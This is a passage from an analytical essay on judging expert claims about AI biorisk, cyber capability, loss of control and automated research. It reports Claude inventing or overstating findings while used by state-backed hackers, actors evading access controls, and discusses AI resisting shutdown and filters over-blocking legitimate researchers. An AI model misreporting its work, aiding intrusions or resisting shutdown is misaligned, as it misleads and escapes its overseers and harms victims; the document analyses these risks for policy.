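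The test results may not explain why OpenAI changed its ruling. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* notes that Agent received the company's first "High" rating in biology and seemed riskier than earlier models on certain tests. But *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* reports that it performed much like o3, which OpenAI had released in April without that rating. If so, OpenAI was mainly applying a lower standard of proof. The month after Agent's rating, OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card gave one of the GPT-5 models the same rating in almost the same words.

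The rating also changed which experts OpenAI needed. According to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, this was the first time OpenAI's argument for releasing a system relied on the system's safeguards and not only on its lack of dangerous abilities. Virologists can judge whether a system has such abilities, but testing whether a determined user can get past its filters is mainly a job for security specialists.

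In 2026, Anthropic ruled that several models had reached CB-1, the threshold for help with known weapons, but not CB-2, the threshold for replacing the experts needed to develop new ones. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic already treats several Claude models as having CB-1 capability and concentrates its tests on CB-2. New tests are unlikely to reverse the CB-1 ruling because few of them address it.

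The reviewers estimate that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the exercises behind the CB-2 ruling on Mythos 5.1, with only three assessing chemical weapons. They find no sign that an outside body checked the conclusion. They also estimate that human participants in one computer-based design task had 2 to 10 times the resources given to the model, which may have made the model look weaker than it is. They still agree that Mythos 5.1 had probably not reached CB-2. Anthropic has since made the same ruling for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2.

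A change in the definition of CB-2 could also reverse a ruling. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold once described help for expert-backed teams with moderate resources. It now requires that a model be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but experts applying the two definitions could reach opposite answers from the same evidence, because a model might help a moderately skilled team a great deal without matching the best specialists.

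### Objections to precaution

Safeguards that block attackers also block legitimate research. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's remark in the *Financial Times* that information used to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". Because attackers are rare, even an accurate filter mostly stops honest people. Suppose 10 out of a million people who ask a model about virology intend harm, and a filter stops nine of them and 1% of everyone else. It will block about 10,000 honest users. The filter could still be worthwhile, but only if blocking each honest user does little harm compared with what the nine attackers might do.

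Companies reply that they can make safeguards narrow and exempt people they trust. Kaplan told Perrigo that Anthropic was trying to block only the most dangerous misuse, such as work that could cause a pandemic. Anthropic offers exemptions to organisations it has vetted and already has a relationship with. This rule suits a large drug company better than a small university laboratory in a poor country.

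Vetting does not keep out every dangerous user either. According to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), Anthropic said in September 2026 that state actors of concern "routinely evade" its access controls. An official weighing a safeguard's costs and benefits should therefore count only the attackers it would actually stop, who may be far fewer than its designers intend.

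Another objection is that people stop listening to repeated alarms. A company that adds safeguards whenever the chance of dangerous uplift is 5% will raise a false alarm about 19 times in 20, even if its probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Each false alarm will look like a mistake unless the company published the probability beforehand. If it labels a model "High" without giving a number, the public can't tell a reasonable precaution from an exaggerated fear. NTI's *Risky Business* praises OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence, but the "High" label becomes less informative if every leading model receives it.

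A few years without an attack would not show that an alarm was false, because the annual risk is low even on Righetti's higher estimate. Any safeguards the company added may also have prevented an attack. Critics can reasonably complain that this makes the alarm impossible to test, so companies need evidence that arrives sooner, such as laboratory trial results.

Surveys can add to the confusion by combining present and future risks. Bettelheim and Owens report that 70% of more than 100 national security experts thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of a biological weapon, or will do so within two to three years. Someone who sees no added risk today could agree with that statement, so the 70% figure is weak support for a ruling on an existing model.

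### Making "cannot rule out" testable

The most serious objection is that no experiment can refute the claim "we cannot rule out uplift", because a trial that finds no difference is still compatible with a small effect. Trials can, however, exclude an effect of a stated size. Active Site's trial gives some evidence against a gain of ten percentage points from mid-2025 models, although a smaller gain remains possible.

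Ruling out smaller gains requires much larger trials. Suppose 6% of novices complete a laboratory task without a model, and the model makes no difference. By a standard calculation, a trial needs about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of excluding a gain of ten percentage points with a 95% confidence interval. Excluding a five-point gain takes about 350 people in each group, and excluding a two-point gain takes about 2,200. At the cost per participant implied by METR's figure for the Active Site trial, the largest of these trials would cost about $55 million. That is small compared with the billions at stake, but staff and time would be harder to find than money.

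A company could therefore name the smallest gain that would justify safeguards and say what evidence would rule it out. Naming a limit is not enough, as Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 shows: the result was below the limit, and the company added safeguards anyway. It could have said beforehand that it would remove or relax them only if the result's whole margin of error was below 2.8. Critics would then have known what to ask for, and Anthropic would have known how large a trial it needed.

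Another proposal is to act in stages. *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk*, from gentic.news, argues that frameworks with a single threshold favour the answer "not crossed", and suggests intermediate warning levels. A model at a lower level could trigger lighter safeguards, such as closer monitoring of biology questions, while the company collects the evidence needed for a stronger measure. A false alarm would then do less harm, so by Rudner's argument the company would need less evidence to act.

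Precaution is easier to defend when a company can undo it. Anthropic can turn a filter off within hours, and in August 2026 it sharply reduced the number of biology requests it blocked. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, cannot get them back. Someone who sees a 5% chance of dangerous uplift might reasonably support a temporary filter on one model and a delay in publishing the weights of another, even if later testing shows that both were unnecessary.

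A reversible safeguard can still last for years if nobody has to reconsider it. A review date would help, especially if the company had to publish its reasons for keeping the safeguard. Automatic expiry is riskier, because the safeguard could lapse while staff were busy with the next model. By the formula above, a safeguard should stay by default if wrongly removing it would be much worse than wrongly keeping it, and expire by default if the reverse is true.

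### Who should set the acceptable risk

A virologist knows more than other people about how viruses spread, but not about how many deaths would justify delaying a vaccine. Experts may have strong opinions on that question, but their training gives those opinions no special authority. They can help by explaining what each choice would probably lead to, as long as they say when they are expressing their own preferences instead.

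At present, companies set most of the limits. Anthropic chose the ratios for its trial and the new wording of CB-2. Perrigo pointed out in 2025 that such policies were voluntary, that the company judged its own compliance, and that breaking one carried no outside penalty except possible reputational damage. Companies know their models best and can act faster than a legislature, but they pay for their safeguards while the public would suffer most of the harm from an epidemic. If a safeguard costs a company $1 billion and prevents $25 billion of expected harm, the public should want it, but the company may lose money by adopting it alone.

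Elected governments have a better claim to decide, because voters can remove them and they already make similar choices about roads and medicines. Righetti cites guidance saying that most US agencies value preventing a death at $5 million to $9 million. Using the same range for AI safeguards would at least treat a death from an epidemic like a death from another cause. Calls for governments to review advanced models are also growing. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful American models for serious national security risks.

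An epidemic would also kill people in countries that had no vote on the decision. Righetti's lowest value per death, $1.3 million, scales the value of a life by income, so it counts deaths in poor countries for less. The US figure doesn't do this, but it reflects what people in a rich country can pay for safety. No expert panel can settle this choice by calculation. Governments could negotiate a shared value, or at least publish what they would decide under each of several values so that other countries could object.

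A legislature could also set a limit on the added risk and leave it to an agency to consult the relevant fields. It would do better to state the limit as a probability or a number of deaths than as a test score, since a ratio like Anthropic's depends on how well the comparison group does. If the limit were a 0.1 percentage point increase in the annual chance of an epidemic, a model that matched Righetti's first scenario would exceed it under both his estimate of 0.9 points and the reviewers' estimate of 0.5. The agency could then require safeguards without waiting for Righetti and the reviewers to agree.

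## Claims about hacking, loss of control and automated research

Experts on hacking sometimes learn the same day that they were wrong, while experts on biological uplift may wait years or never find out. This difference affects how much of the procedure for the epidemic claim an official needs for other claims about AI, and how much of it will work.

### Checking claims about hacking

The claim that an AI model gives hackers meaningful uplift divides into questions that specialists can often test on real software.

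| Component question | Community with the most evidence | How soon a wrong answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model find real flaws in software? | People who maintain the software | Hours or days |
| Can it turn a flaw into a working attack, known as an exploit? | Exploit researchers | Days, since the attack works or fails |
| Can it carry an attack through a whole network? | AI evaluators, professional security testers | Days on a simulated network, unclear on a defended one |
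| Do real attackers gain from it? | Incident investigators, AI companies | Months, if the companies share evidence |
| How much damage would follow? | Infrastructure operators, insurers | Years |

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) called it "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected organisations, so they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar.

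Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program installed on billions of devices, soon judged the model on his own code. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) reports that the model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could use. Curl's security team spent a few hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the last was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing".

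He did not doubt that AI is good at finding flaws. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months, so the easier bugs were gone by the time Mythos Preview searched the code. It might have found far more in a program that nobody had scanned.

Stenberg and Anthropic were also partly answering different questions. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding flaws from exploiting them. Curl's maintainers had tested only how well the model finds them. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of which measure exploiting, and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded more than three and a half times as many serious vulnerabilities as their 2025 average. But Anthropic had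 offered up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending.

Other critics objected to Anthropic's count. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* points out that the company extrapolated its claim of thousands of severe flaws from 198 that people had reviewed. A random sample of 198 can estimate the share of genuine flaws to within about seven percentage points, so the method is sound if the sample resembled the rest. Outsiders could not easily check whether it did, because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers.

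Experts can still disagree about standards when feedback is fast. In November 2026, an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 more vulnerability reports. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. One of the rejected reports recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. So 91% of the reports identified a real fault, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Some of that gap reflects the maintainers' choice of standard rather than model error, because curl had recently become stricter about what it counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

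AI evaluators cared more about whether their tests resembled a real target. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours for a human expert. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, two equally capable models would differ by at least that much more than a third of the time.

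The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI said it could not be sure that the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The model also already had access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. Some of the public argument came from confusion between model versions. Epoch AI found that people who thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 were often citing tests of an earlier version.

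### An attack known mainly from one company's records

Claims about real attacks are harder to check, because victims and AI companies hold most of the evidence. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, but added that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them.

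Network defenders complained that they could not use the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise, traces of an attack that other organisations can look for on their own systems. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that without them, other organisations could not tell whether the same hackers had attacked them. According to SC Media, security specialists usually also expect outside validation and statements from government agencies. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the company had shared indicators privately with organisations that had agreements with it.

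Other specialists questioned how much of the work AI had done. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote that outsiders didn't know which tasks AI had sped up and which standard tools could have done.

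Easterly's objection matters most for judging uplift. The 80–90% figure describes how the hackers divided the work between people and AI. Uplift depends on how much more the same hackers achieved than they could have with ordinary automated tools, and Anthropic's report does not include that comparison.

In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein roughly estimated that the operation would have taken a team of about ten without AI. If one or two people ran it, that fits Anthropic's estimate that people supplied 10–20% of the effort. But Klein also said the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, which people did beforehand and which neither figure seems to include. The same article opens by saying that Anthropic claimed at least 30 breaches, although the company had confirmed only a handful.

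The critics were right that the public evidence could not establish uplift, but they did not show that the attack was less serious than Anthropic said. An outside team of incident investigators could have settled much of the dispute by reading the logs in confidence and publishing how often people had to step in.

### What AI experts know about loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. The risk that this causes a catastrophe depends on whether future systems will have aims of their own, whether they would resist being switched off, whether people would notice in time, and how much harm such a system could do.

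AI evaluators can test existing models for signs of resistance, and small incidents can correct a mistaken judgement about those models within weeks. But nobody can yet check whether the results will hold for much more capable systems. If they don't, people may discover the error too late to correct it.

Many AI researchers have not studied the main arguments, although they are the obvious community to ask. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics. About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This endorsement is weaker than it sounds because 43% of respondents agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

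Field also asked about instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main objectives. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of it, but in his detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the remaining 16% or so knew a little.

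Field suggests that some experts doubt the danger because they don't know the research. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. An AI researcher who makes that claim without knowing the arguments against it may be trespassing in Ballantyne's sense, even though the subject is AI.

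But specialists also ignore theories they have good reason to think unpromising. Few astronomers could define the technical terms of astrology, and their ignorance doesn't count against their opinion of it. Worrying about AI may also give people a reason to learn the vocabulary, rather than the vocabulary leading them to worry.

Several of Field's results make missing knowledge look like a small part of the explanation:

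- Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.
- About half of respondents (51%) expected advanced AI systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, so many accepted the idea without knowing its name.
- Some 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in the theory of machine learning, which suggests that not knowing a term is a poor test of competence.
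- Reading a short passage about AI risk did not significantly change people's opinions, although a longer course might have done.

The sample is too small and unusual to settle the matter. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied. The percentages he gives for each profession fit a total of 86 people, not 111, which would mean only eight were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded his study.

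A better survey would ask sceptics to state the argument for instrumental convergence and say which step they reject. Researchers could also use the imitation test, which checks whether a sceptic can pass for a safety researcher under questioning. A sceptic who passed would understand the theory well, while one who failed might not know the theory they were rejecting.

### Who are the experts on AI catastrophe?

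The economist Tyler Cowen raised this question in a 2023 Bloomberg column, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Who are the real AI experts?* He wrote that national security specialists regularly deal with serious dangers, but that he had not seen many of them resign to warn the public about AI. He thought most opinions on the subject came from people's prior beliefs. His own were that decentralised societies are fairly robust and that intelligence is not the dominant factor in social affairs. He said people who feared AI tended to believe the opposite, and asked which experts could judge whose beliefs were more realistic.

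Cowen's evidence about security specialists was weak even then. Officials seldom resign over a danger outside their own responsibilities, and their silence may have meant only that they had not studied AI. They do have relevant knowledge of how hostile groups gain money, access and influence. But their experience is with human opponents, so they would need AI researchers to explain how an AI system might differ.

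AI researchers know how the systems work and can recognise impossible claims about them, but most of them work on improving one part of a system and have no training in predicting its effects on the world. Safety researchers have thought longest about how control could fail. Most of them chose the subject because they were worried, so a survey of them would have the same bias as a survey of virologists who work on AI biosecurity.

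Safety engineers, who study how aircraft and power stations fail, have a long record of preventing accidents in complicated systems. They could judge whether a company's monitoring would catch a fault and whether its emergency procedures would work under pressure. But their usual methods rely on knowing what each component does, and nobody can yet explain a large AI model component by component.

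Some people argue that the claim is about the future of humanity, which makes historians, economists and philosophers relevant too. A prediction that AI will end civilisation conflicts with many other informed expectations about the coming century, and AI researchers are not trained to compare them. It is hard to decide who qualifies, because nearly everyone has opinions about the future and few have a record of being right about it. Forecasting tournaments cover too short a period to provide such a record. MIT's Delphi study avoided the problem by admitting only people who already worked on AI governance or risk.

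Disagreement among experts does not show that AI is safe. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the disagreement a sign of an immature field. AI companies can build something dangerous despite this immaturity, because they can train powerful systems without understanding how they work inside. Immaturity is usually more reassuring. Physicists, for example, could not have built a nuclear bomb while they still disagreed about the structure of matter.

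That argument removes one reason for reassurance but gives little support to the claim of catastrophe, because experts would also disagree if the danger were speculative and the evidence thin. The supplement advises readers to judge the arguments for themselves, but Levy's objection about skilled debaters applies to that advice.

No group has a strong enough case to speak for the others. An official could ask AI evaluators whether current models resist shutdown, safety engineers whether a company's controls would hold, and security officials what a system would need to do great harm. The hardest question is whether evidence from current models applies to much more capable ones, and no community has a record of answering it correctly.

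### Automated research

AI companies increasingly use AI to develop better AI. The claim about automated research is that this will speed up progress, perhaps so much that each improvement arrives sooner than the last. Machine-learning researchers know which tasks a model can do, but most of the remaining questions are at least partly economic.

| Component question | Community with the most evidence | How soon a wrong answer shows |
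|---|---|---|
| Which research tasks can AI do? | Machine-learning researchers, AI evaluators | Weeks |
| How much time does it save its users? | Economists and others who run workplace trials | Months |
| How much faster does the whole project go? | Economists, with research managers | Months or years |
| Can extra labour make up for scarce computing power? | Economists, with machine-learning researchers | Years |
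| Do new ideas become harder to find? | Economists who study innovation | Years |

The two communities can agree about what AI does and still disagree about how much it speeds up research. Suppose a share s of the work goes k times as fast, and every project needs the same mix of tasks as before. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

If half the work goes 100 times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.98 times as fast, because the other half takes just as long as before. But researchers may be able to replace slow tasks with fast ones, for example by running many quick experiments instead of planning carefully. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists often use for such substitution, the project would go 10 times as fast (the square root of 100). A machine-learning researcher could measure the hundredfold gain perfectly and still not know from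 that measurement which estimate was closer.

Anthropic was answering the question about whole projects when it stated publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Outside economists could contribute little on that question because of Anthropic's redactions.

Researchers' own accounts are a poor substitute for measurement. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had saved them 20% of their time. Economists had predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%, so a claim may still need a trial even when experts from different fields agree on it.

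The trial used AI tools from early 2025, so its result is weak evidence about current ones. When METR tried to repeat it, many developers were unwilling to work without AI. METR reported in February 2026 that the new data suggested a speed-up but were unreliable, partly because the developers who refused may have been those who gained most from AI. Trials like this could therefore become a weaker source of correction as AI becomes more useful.

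Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on a further economic question. The economist Charles Jones published a model in 1995 in which more research effort speeds up growth but past discoveries can make new ones harder. In a version adapted to AI software, if R is research effort and A is the software's efficiency, the growth rate of A is proportional to

R^λ ÷ A^β

where λ measures the benefit of extra effort and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If AI systems do the research and their effective number grows in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency makes growth about 15% faster. With β at 0.9, each doubling makes growth about 13% slower, and the acceleration never starts.

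Nobody has measured these numbers well for AI. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues found in 2020 that keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An economist may expect AI software to follow the same pattern, while a machine-learning researcher may think that current methods leave many easy improvements to find. Both are extrapolating, and which of them is right matters more to the forecast than another test of what models can do.

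### How much of the biological procedure carries over

When a claim can be checked quickly, officials don't need to pool expert opinions about it. Curl's maintainers, for example, can find out whether a reported flaw is real. Their verdicts could also provide answers to seed questions for Cooke's method. An analyst could have asked security researchers and AI evaluators to predict how many of the 45 reports curl would accept, scored them within weeks, and used the scores to weight their answers about other software. Those scores would be little help in identifying who can best predict the damage from a major attack.

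Pooling also requires agreement on how much each community's estimates should count. If the concerned and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration had equal weight, the pooled chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 would be about 10%. If the sceptics had nine times the weight, it would be about 2%. No test yet shows which weighting is better, so an official would learn more about loss of control from the separate estimates and the reasons for them than from a pooled figure.

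Experts can judge a claim that rests on private evidence only if they can see that evidence. An AI company could let economists examine how long each kind of research task took before and after it introduced AI, and let them publish the overall pattern without describing the research. Embedded evaluators already have much of the access this would require, but their teams would need an economist to estimate from the records how much faster the whole company was working.
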